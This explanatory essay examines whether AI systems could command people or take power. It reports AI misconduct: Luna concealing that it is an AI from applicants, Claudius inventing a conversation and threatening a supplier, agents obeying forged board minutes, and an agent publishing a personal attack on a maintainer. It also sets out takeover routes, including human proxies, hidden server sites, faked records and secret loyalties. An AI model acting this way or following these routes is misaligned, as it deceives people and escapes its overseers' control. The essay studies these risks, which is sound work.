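Suppose humans and a capable AI have conflicting goals. Humans can switch the AI off at will, so it has a reason to disable them first. Suppose also that each side gets 3 if both leave the other alone and 1 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A promise not to switch the AI off wouldn't help much, because humans would gain by breaking it.

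Now suppose the two sides can trade, which is worth a further 4 to each over time, but only while both keep the peace. Peace is now worth 7 to each side, more than the 5 from a surprise attack, so each does best to keep the peace if it expects the other to. But if either expects an attack, it still does better to attack, since 1 is more than 0. Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, as it does for officers deciding whether to join a coup.

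The argument depends on the AI needing human trading partners. If it could win easily and then do all the work itself, a surprise attack might be worth 10 to it, and trade worth 4 wouldn't deter it. The argument also depends on the AI believing that human courts would rule in its favour against humans.

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that granting AI almost any rights, including by allowing companies run only by machines, would put humans on a slippery slope to losing power. They want natural persons to keep control of AI systems, which should be registered and make decisions that people can read in court. They object to Delaware's plan because it would in practice give an AI agent the rights of a corporation.

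An AI with a fortune would have something to lose in a conflict, but it would also have more to fight with. For example, it could own a mine itself instead of relying on a proxy. Nobody has tried giving an AI property rights, so it is hard to tell which effect would be larger.

### Leasing a warehouse in Leeds

Suppose an AI wants to found an English company and lease a warehouse in Leeds for ten years. It can write good emails, it has access to money, and one human is willing to help.

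| Step | What software can do | What the law needs from a human |
|---|---|---|
| Write the company's rules | All of it | Nothing |
| Find a shareholder | Prepare the papers | A human, or an existing company, must own the shares |
| Appoint a director | Fill in the form | A human aged 16 or over must agree to serve and prove their identity |
| Provide an official address | Find and rent one | Post must be able to reach someone acting for the company |
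| Open a bank account | Fill in the application | The bank must identify the owner and whoever acts for the company |
| Choose a building and agree the rent | Search, email and phone | Nothing |
| Sign the lease | Draft and check it | The director must sign a deed in front of a witness, or two directors must sign |
| Register the lease | Prepare the application | Someone must usually confirm the parties' identities |

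One person could be the shareholder, the director and the bank's contact. Only signing the lease requires two people in the same place, and a neighbour could be the witness. Having a second director would remove that requirement, and so would a lease of three years or less at a market rent, because English law doesn't normally require a deed for one.

The human's work might take a few hours, spread over the days or weeks the bank takes to approve the account. It would also be wise to have someone inspect the warehouse's roof, though the law doesn't require it. Landlords often ask the director of a new company to guarantee the rent personally, which the law doesn't require either, and a helper who had agreed to lend a name might refuse.

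These rules would therefore only delay the AI, as long as it had its helper. They also put the director's name on a public register, where anyone can look up what other companies that person directs. If the company stopped paying its rent, the landlord could sue it and send bailiffs, and if it had committed fraud, the police could start by questioning the director.

The record becomes more of a problem as the AI's plans grow. One director with one warehouse attracts no attention, but the same name on a thousand companies would look odd to a bank, as the Sark directorships eventually did to the courts. The AI could recruit a thousand directors instead, but any of them might reveal the arrangement.

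The helper also gains power over the AI. As sole shareholder and director, the helper legally controls the company, which holds the lease and the money in the bank. If the helper shut the AI out and let the warehouse to somebody else, the AI couldn't sue, because legally it was never a party to any of these arrangements.

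## What have AI systems managed to run through digital channels so far?

An AI that wants to rent business premises needs a human to sign the lease and own the company. An agent called Luna has had that help in San Francisco since the spring of 2026. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI agents run real businesses, signed a three-year lease on a shop and put Luna in charge of it. Luna has hired people and given them instructions, and in August it agreed to the dismissal of one of them. The shop loses money, as do several other businesses that AI agents have run, but profit matters less to the argument about command than whether people did what the AI asked and whether they knew it was an AI.

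### Luna's shop

Luna, an AI store manager, runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Stan (2026), *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, it began with a budget of $100,000, a company card, an internet connection and instructions to set up a profitable shop. Luna chose the name, stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It watches the shop through security cameras and does everything else by email, phone and card. The staff do the physical work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes them greeting customers and restocking shelves.

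Strangers were fairly willing to deal with Luna. A muralist took the commission, local artists let the shop sell their work, and people applied for the jobs. But some applicants didn't know an AI was interviewing them. Luna chose not to mention it when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring someone, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' own account. Particle.news' *AI Agent Runs San Francisco Store as Autonomous Boss* reports that Luna did tell candidates who asked. Some suppliers stopped answering its messages. *On Running a Real Business*, a page from the shop written in Luna's name, lists "vendors who ghost me" among the difficulties of the job.

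Luna's employees know it is an AI, and they don't always follow its instructions. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a clerk who told IEEE Spectrum that he was almost running the shop himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check the back room because that would leave nobody watching the shop. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover for a loose coaster in photographs of the floor and asked him to remove it. He still calls it a "decent manager" and likes its flexibility about time off. An employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that working under "a damn near non-entity" was the easiest job he had ever had. ynet's *לראשונה* (2026) reports that other workers found having an AI boss nauseating.

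In Simon's terms, the clerk's zone of acceptance is narrow. He weighs each of Luna's orders and drops the ones that seem pointless. This may be good for the shop, since he is often right where Luna is wrong. He also risks little by ignoring Luna, because Andon Labs formally employs everyone who works there, on guaranteed pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

According to the SFGate report that Slashdot quotes, the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 by September, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI. At that rate of loss, about $8,000 a month, the money would run out the following spring, about two years before the end of the lease. But $8,000 a month would hardly cover rent and wages for a shop in that part of the city, so Andon Labs is probably paying some of the bills separately.

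### Seventeen late shifts

*Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME, reports that in August Andon Labs announced what it believed was the first case of an AI boss firing a human. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The AI boss, Luna, had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It had given warnings and arranged extra training, but had taken no further action.

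Eventually someone at Andon Labs told Luna to look up its rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that Luna first recommended a formal warning. Luna agreed to dismissal only after the human had told it about the earlier warnings and prompted it again. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation. A human then told the worker, because Luna had recommended doing so in a conversation.

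So Luna acted more like a line manager whom head office has told to deal with a problem. When United Furniture's board fired 2,700 people by text, no one else had to approve the decision, but Luna's recommendation would have had no effect if Andon Labs had disagreed.

Lukas Petersson, one of Andon Labs' founders, said a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner, and took this as evidence against the fear that AI managers would be ruthless. Being slow to fire people is reassuring for employees, but it weakens an AI that rules by giving orders. If dismissal is the main penalty for disobedience, as Raith argues, a manager that forgets its own rules gives people little reason to follow them. Better memory would fix most of this, so the weakness may not last long.

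### The office shop

Luna's predecessor was much easier to pressure. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Anthropic and Andon Labs let an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for paying. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and had to avoid going bankrupt. Andon Labs' staff stocked the fridge at Claudius's request for an hourly fee.

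The customers were mostly Anthropic employees, who knew Claudius was an AI and enjoyed testing it. They talked it into giving them discounts and free goods, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* reports that it also sold items below cost. One customer pointed out that an employee discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were employees. Claudius agreed and announced that the discounts would end, but offered them again within days.

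At the end of March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone at Andon Labs who didn't exist. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking company. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer. The threat was empty because Andon Labs had set up the whole shop and could have replaced Claudius far more easily than the reverse.

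In a second phase, which Anthropic described later in 2025, the two companies gave Claudius a newer model, better tools and a boss, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. Weeks with a loss became rare. But Claudius still had trouble when people broke the rules. When someone reported that goods were being taken without payment, Claudius offered that person a job as a security guard at $10 an hour. This was well below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

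In late 2025, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, a version of Claudius ran a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where journalists persuaded it to give away its snacks and a PlayStation 5. Seymour Cash, the other agent, then stopped the giveaways. A reporter responded with a forged document about the company's legal status and fake board minutes saying the board had suspended Seymour's powers. The two agents discussed the documents and accepted them, and everything was free again. The business ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

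The journalists had carried out a small coup for fun, using only documents. Like the First Emperor's son, the agents obeyed a forged order without checking it with the people who had real authority over them. An AI that rules through messages is open to the same frauds as the people it commands. Later agents seem harder to fool. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs' vending agents have since refused illegal requests and a forged letter.

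### Eggs, a picnic and a hiking trip

Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, which an AI called Mona manages. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers, according to Fortune. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, repeats some of Andon Labs' stories about what Mona then bought. It ordered 120 eggs, though the café had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes kept going off.

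The suppliers evidently delivered all this, since the payments were good and they had no reason to care what the eggs were for. The baristas set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see the strangest things Mona had bought. It's a good example of the difference between paying people and commanding them. Suppliers accepted Mona's money as readily as anyone's, but the staff made a public joke of its judgement. Such mockery could be dangerous to a ruler, as the jeering was to Ceaușescu, but it probably matters very little in a café.

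In June 2025, four AI agents in a public project called AI Village also organised an event. Their task was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They publicised a gathering in Dolores Park in San Francisco, and 23 people came. A human volunteer ran the gathering on the day. The guests knew that AI agents had invited them, which was probably why most of them came. Novelty has presumably helped Luna too, and it will wear off as AI-run businesses become common.

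The journalist Evan Ratliff went further and staffed a start-up, HurumoAI, almost entirely with AI agents, an experiment discussed on Scientific American's podcast. The agents took orders readily but were hard to stop. When some of them claimed in the company chat to have spent the weekend hiking, Ratliff joked that this sounded like a staff retreat, and they began planning one. They exchanged more than 150 messages, many after he had asked them to stop, until they had used up the $30 of credit he had bought for them. So an AI that commanded other AIs might face less defiance than Luna does, but it would have trouble getting its subordinates to stop.

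### Helpers who see one piece of the plan

Unlike Andon Labs' clerks and baristas, people who take single jobs from an AI agent often can't see the whole business. For example, a February 2026 advertisement on RentAHuman, a service for agents that want to hire people, offered a job bringing a cold Pepsi to a man outside a club in Barcelona at 7:30 pm. Somebody who took the job would have no way of knowing what else the agent was arranging. The service is new and some of its users call it a scam, so it is weak evidence of how many people would take such work.

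Joshua Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* examines who would be legally responsible if the jobs added up to a crime. English law treats someone who unknowingly helps a criminal as an innocent agent, and holds the person who planned the crime guilty. But an AI can't be guilty, because it isn't a legal person. If its user never intended a crime and its developer didn't foresee one, there may be nobody to hold responsible. Krook proposes strict liability for users and the people they hire, which would make them liable for commonly known risks even if they intended no harm.

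People can't refuse to join a plan they don't know about, so their ignorance makes recruitment easier. But each job has to look innocent by itself, which limits what an AI can ask for. Krook points out that if the user is anonymous, the hired helper may be the only human the police can identify, and the police would have a strong incentive to find a way to hold that person responsible. If courts adopted his proposal, people would have good reason to question an AI's odd requests or charge more for them.

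### Research at Anthropic

AI agents do much more valuable work inside the companies that build them. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" refers to Claude's share in directing the research, under human supervision, and doesn't mean that a quarter of Anthropic's researchers took orders from it. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, which might overstate what Claude did or miss work that people did away from their computers.

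*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the AI agents that employees worked with interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The company now produces more code per person, closes more sales per salesperson and processes more contracts. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, so employees instead build tools that show them what the agents are doing. Hiring managers look more for judgement and less for technical expertise.

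Formally, the agents obey the people at Anthropic. But a supervisor who can't read all the work has to trust summaries of it, much as the East India Company's directors had to trust letters from Calcutta. An AI could gain influence this way without giving anyone an order, as long as its supervisors were happy with the results. This seems a more plausible route to power than Luna's checklist, since it depends on people having too little time rather than on their willingness to obey a machine. But Anthropic's figures measure how much work people have delegated, and contain no sign that Claude has used that work to get something its supervisors didn't want.

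### What the sponsor lent

All of these agents had a sponsor. Andon Labs gave Luna its money and signed the lease, and the staff have a legal employer who will pay them regardless of what Luna does. When Luna gets stuck, it asks what it calls "the Board". Anthropic pays for the computing power that Claude uses for research, and its managers decide which projects to pursue. The cases therefore can't show whether people would take orders from an AI without a sponsor. They also can't show strategic leverage, because hardly anyone wanted these projects to fail. Bored journalists in one newsroom came closest to being opponents, and they defeated the agent there.

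The sponsors also decide which stories the public hears. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that the company builds autonomous organisations to expose safety problems early, so it has a reason to publish failures as well as successes. Amusing failures also attract attention, which is useful to the company now that it has something to sell. In September 2026 it announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business to AI agents with access to email, phones and bank accounts. If many owners use it, there will soon be a much larger and less carefully chosen set of cases, though all of them will have sponsors too.

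In February 2026, an AI agent came closer to acting without anybody's backing. The agent, whose owner was anonymous, offered code to a free software project, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps run the project, rejected it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* reports that the agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him, which Shambaugh saw as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. Somebody had set the agent up and was paying to run it, but it had no standing in the project and nothing to offer him, so it could only try to damage his reputation. Shambaugh published his own account and didn't accept the code.

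## Could an AI keep its power if people turned against it?

The owner of the agent that attacked Shambaugh could have stopped it at any time, and Andon Labs could close Luna's shop whenever it likes. An AI with strategic leverage would have to keep operating while capable people tried to shut it down. This is the hardest test of the fourth premise, that the sender of an order needs nothing else. Holden Karnofsky thinks AIs could pass this test if there were enough of them, even if they were no smarter than people.

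### Several hundred million remote workers

The argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* begins with the cost of computing. Karnofsky supposes that training the first AI able to do whatever a person can do remotely takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second. He adapted both figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The computing that went into training could then run the AI for

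10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.

This is about 317 million years, enough for 317 million copies to work for a year each. Karnofsky estimates that this many copies would be more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on each one, so he thinks there could soon be billions.

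The result depends heavily on how much computing the training takes. If training took only 10²⁷ operations and running each copy took as much computing as before, the same calculation would give 317,000 copies. So if human-level AI took less computing to train than Karnofsky supposed, it might arrive sooner but in smaller numbers. Its owner would probably have other computers to run more copies on, but would have to take them away from paying customers.

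Karnofsky also makes several assumptions about what the copies could do, and the evidence of 2026 bears on some of them:

- The AIs can do more or less any intellectual work that a person can do from a computer. They already do a lot of it, but Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked results and open-ended ones. Expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote for their tests. Defeating a civilisation is about as open-ended as a task can be.
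- They can break into computers. The evidence for this is now strong. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's model Claude Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.
- Enough people will help them, knowingly or not. People do take odd jobs from AI agents, and some Americans looked after laptops for North Korean workers. But nobody has yet had to decide whether to help an AI that was openly fighting their own government.
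- The AIs share a goal that conflicts with ours, and they cooperate with one another. Karnofsky assumes this for the sake of argument, because he is asking what would happen in a conflict and not how likely one is.
- They can find somewhere to run where nobody can switch them off.

### Somewhere to run

Karnofsky accepts that people could shut down or attack the relatively few places where most servers are. In his main scenario, the AIs therefore behave well for years while companies put them to work throughout the economy. Meanwhile, the AIs look for what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they can safely run servers and eventually build weapons.

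The AIs could give a human ally a profitable trading strategy, and the ally could use the proceeds to rent servers. The authorities would have trouble spotting the site because it would officially belong to a person. Or the AIs could take over a company's own servers and fake the records so that they seemed to be working for the company. If they already operated a country's drones, they might defend territory or make a deal with a government for protection. Karnofsky thinks that once a headquarters was well enough armed, people would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

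He doesn't think keeping AI scarce would make people safe. A single AI might hack into a few servers, copy itself and recruit allies, who would look like ordinary people renting computers to trade shares.

How well an AI's headquarters could be hidden depends on its size. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so on Karnofsky's figures one chip could run ten copies of the AI. Including its share of the power used by servers and cooling, each chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts.

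| Copies | Chips | Electricity | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 140 kilowatts | About 100 American homes |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 140 megawatts | A small city |
| 317 million | 32 million | 44 gigawatts | Great Britain on a winter evening |

Newer chips need less power for the same work, but no chip runs at its maximum speed all the time. A thousand copies could probably run unnoticed in a rented room. A million would need a large industrial site with its own grid connection, and the electricity company would want to know who was paying. The 317 million copies could run only in data centres that people had built for their own purposes and knew about.

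The AIs could spread out instead, as Karnofsky suggests. Suppose they had 20 sites and the authorities had a 90% chance of finding and closing each one. If these chances were independent, the authorities would close all 20 only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). But spreading out also makes secrecy harder. If each site had a 10% chance of discovery while the AIs were still preparing, the chance that all 20 stayed secret would also be 12%. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, since a captured helper might lead the police to other sites.

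Karnofsky warns that early signs of trouble might not help much, because in civil wars and revolutions people start fighting quickly once they see a chance to win together. But the AIs, like officers in a coup, would have to coordinate. A copy that rebelled alone would lose its server and give away the plan. Copies of one model might predict each other better than officers can, but companies would be running many different models. The people trying to stop the AIs would have to coordinate too. If only one company switched off its AI, it would lose business to its rivals, and the AIs elsewhere would keep running.

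### Keeping the machines running

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, argues against this kind of scenario in a 2025 journal paper, *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human abilities.) He thinks it is a fallacy that a machine that calculates better than people would gain unlimited power over physical resources and social institutions. A program can design a power station, but building and running one takes fuel, materials and construction workers, all of which people own or control.

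An AI could survive a strike by data-centre repair staff for a while, though its computing power would shrink as parts failed. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and attributed most of them to faulty hardware. Software handled nearly all of them automatically by restarting the job or moving it to other machines.

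Cutting off the electricity would work much faster. Backup generators usually have enough diesel for a few days at most, and a fuel company can refuse to deliver more. Engineers can disconnect one known building without blacking out the city around it. Disconnection would be harder if the AIs were spread across data centres that hospitals and banks also relied on.

Replacement chips would be the hardest thing for an AI to supply for itself. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, which depends on thousands of suppliers. If the people who work in this supply chain turned against the AI, it would have to rely on the chips it already had or take over the chain, which spans several continents.

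Gene Sharp counted skills and material resources among the things a ruler loses when people stop cooperating, and an AI would depend on both. Karnofsky answers that the AIs could get robots to do the work. Those robots would also have to mine, repair power lines and make more robots, and building them in secret would be a very large project. Mueller's objection is therefore strong if an AI rebels soon, but it would be much weaker if people had already built a mostly robotic economy because it was cheaper.

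### Why being clever might not be enough

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people thousands of years ago but far more power because of better technology. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that societies should focus on limiting the power that AI systems acquire, and shouldn't assume that this power will grow automatically with the systems' intelligence.

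In their November 2026 statement with Rishi Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how quickly society is transformed. Their example is medicine, where AI may find drugs faster but clinical trials still take years.

This is a good reason to expect AI's benefits to arrive slowly, but it is less useful for predicting how a conflict would go. Some of the delay in a clinical trial comes from rules, and an AI fighting its regulators would not wait for their approval. It would still have to wait for chemical reactions to finish, for factories to be built, and for people to decide whether to help it.

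In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace puts more weight on other people's help. ("X-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction.) She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do this because his society has accumulated knowledge and lets him use it. How much power he gets from that society depends on whether anyone employs him, pays him, or listens to him, and on his rights. People could withhold most of these things from an AI.

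Grace also doubts that a somewhat superhuman AI could quickly invent decisive weapons. The Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the twentieth century's greatest mathematicians, among them. Karnofsky's scenario largely avoids this objection, because several hundred million human-level AIs would be a society in themselves. Grace accepts that AIs with as much total ability as a million human civilisations could probably take over the world, but she thinks AIs with only slightly more than von Neumann probably couldn't.

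So they disagree mainly about who keeps the proceeds of the AIs' work. Grace expects owners to sell the work and keep the money, leaving the AIs with no fortune to spend on a takeover. Karnofsky expects the AIs to divert some of it. Even a small diversion could be dangerous, because 0.1% of the working time of 317 million copies is equivalent to 317,000 full-time workers. Grace still regards existential risk from AI as a reasonable concern, and thinks persuasive AIs could be a constant temptation to hand over power.

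People resisting a takeover would also have AI. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, suggests that cheap models could watch more capable ones for plotting, and that billions of other AI agents might already exist and oppose one that tried to take power. He is reviewing a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on our side, and that the agents might collude. Kraus answers that even imperfect alignment (getting AIs to pursue the goals people intend) might be enough to keep some of them from colluding. If he is right, defenders need only some AIs to stay loyal, whereas Karnofsky's scenario requires most of them to rebel.

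### Nineteen days in June

A dispute in 2026 tested who could switch off an AI. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Amazon researchers then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models. According to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), a letter issued under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

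Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. Its tests found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. But it complied, and trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to both models the next day.

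The government had taken the company's most advanced models out of public use with a letter and no physical force, so this is also an example of power through words. Anthropic has offices, bank accounts and executives whom a court can punish, and it obeyed even though the order's legal basis was uncertain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog suggests that the order stretched export-control law.

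The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI agreed, and it received approval for a broad launch on 8 July, according to a report cited in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank argues that the government's "voluntary" system for new models is voluntary in name only. The government had still not published the system's rules as of October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. That month a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, argued that export controls could keep AI companies in line. "You can't give models the control over humans," he said (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

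The episode is strong evidence that a government can control an AI company, but much weaker evidence that it could control an AI. Anthropic was willing to comply, and there is no sign that the models tried to prevent the suspension. Suspending access also left the trained models intact on the company's computers. If a model had already copied itself to a headquarters of the kind Karnofsky describes, a letter to Anthropic would not have affected that copy.

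A letter to the developer also can't recall a model whose *weights*, the numbers that make it work, are public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but he thinks export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate, since every copy of a model needs them to run.

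Even a model that a single company controls may be hard to keep switched off. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* argues that the June order was hard to sustain because similar capabilities were still available elsewhere. Pressure to restore a model could be greater still if thousands of organisations relied on it and had no substitute.

### Soldiers who can't refuse

In the June dispute, the officials who gave the order and the executives who received it all wanted people to stay in charge. But a president or chief executive might welcome an AI's help in seizing power. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that even dictators have needed soldiers, civil servants and workers, who could refuse to help. If AI systems and robots did these jobs and obeyed one person, strikes and mutinies would be much less effective. Arendt's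 worry about robot soldiers would then apply to the whole state.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three sources of danger. A head of state could openly have military and government AI built to put his orders above the law. A company's leaders could give AI systems *secret loyalties*, so that the systems seemed to serve everyone until a coup began. An AI with a secret loyalty could build it into the next generation of systems, and eventually into military ones. Finally, a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or hack into an army's existing robots. The plotters might need only part of the army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when others didn't intervene.

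A jeering crowd or a defiant president on television can change an officer's guess about which side will win, and so whom he obeys, but it wouldn't affect a machine that just follows its commander. The plotters would still have to worry about technicians and any remaining human units.

Fewer helpers are also cheaper to keep loyal. A ruler with $5 billion a year for bonuses can give each helper $2,500 if he needs 2 million soldiers and officials, or $1 million if he needs only 5,000 technicians. But each technician would be harder to replace and could demand more, like the only manager who knew how to run Hart's coal mine. The ruler would have a strong incentive to automate their jobs too.

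These coups weaken the argument that power depends on consent, but they put a human in power. An AI would take that power only if it stopped obeying him. By then the ruler would have dismissed most of the people who could have helped him resist it. He would have to trust whoever had trained his robot guards, and he might have no way to check whether the training had worked.

Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups and have outsiders inspect the systems for secret loyalties. It also recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The training would lead AI systems to refuse such orders much as a soldier might refuse to fire on a crowd. They would have to keep refusing under pressure from a determined commander in chief, and the experiments on cheating suggest that today's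 models refuse dishonest instructions much less often than people do.

### Ten caseworkers

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people, it argues. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and labour has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, that reason would weaken, and voting might not be enough to replace it. Changes in one area could also speed up changes in another. For example, companies that employ hardly anyone could use their profits to influence the law.

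Suppose a benefits office has 200 caseworkers, who each decide ten claims a day. It brings in an AI to draft the decisions, and a caseworker checks and signs every one. The drafts are good, so after two years the staff check only one in twenty. The office stops replacing people who leave. Ten years later it has ten caseworkers, who could decide 100 of the 2,000 daily claims without the AI. If a new minister then distrusts the AI and switches it off, 95% of claimants will have to wait.

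Everyone in this story consented to each step, and the AI never gave an order. The minister can legally switch it off but may not dare to, because her own voters would suffer. Sharp's remedy of withdrawing cooperation would do little good, because the public would depend on the AI more than it depended on them.

Grace notes that the usual argument for AI risk also implies that large companies should destroy us, since they pursue goals that differ from ours and can do far more than any individual. One possible reason they haven't is that companies are made of people, who can rein them in to some extent. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which companies would have fewer and fewer people able to do this.

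Gradual change does leave time to respond. Kapoor and colleagues call for more work on resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's risks. In June 2026, people who lost access to Fable 5 could go back to older models or use a competitor's. The benefits office could keep 40 trained caseworkers instead of ten and have them work without the AI for a week each year. In an emergency, they could then decide a fifth of the claims, starting with the most urgent, but the office would pay 30 extra salaries every year for a backup it might never need.
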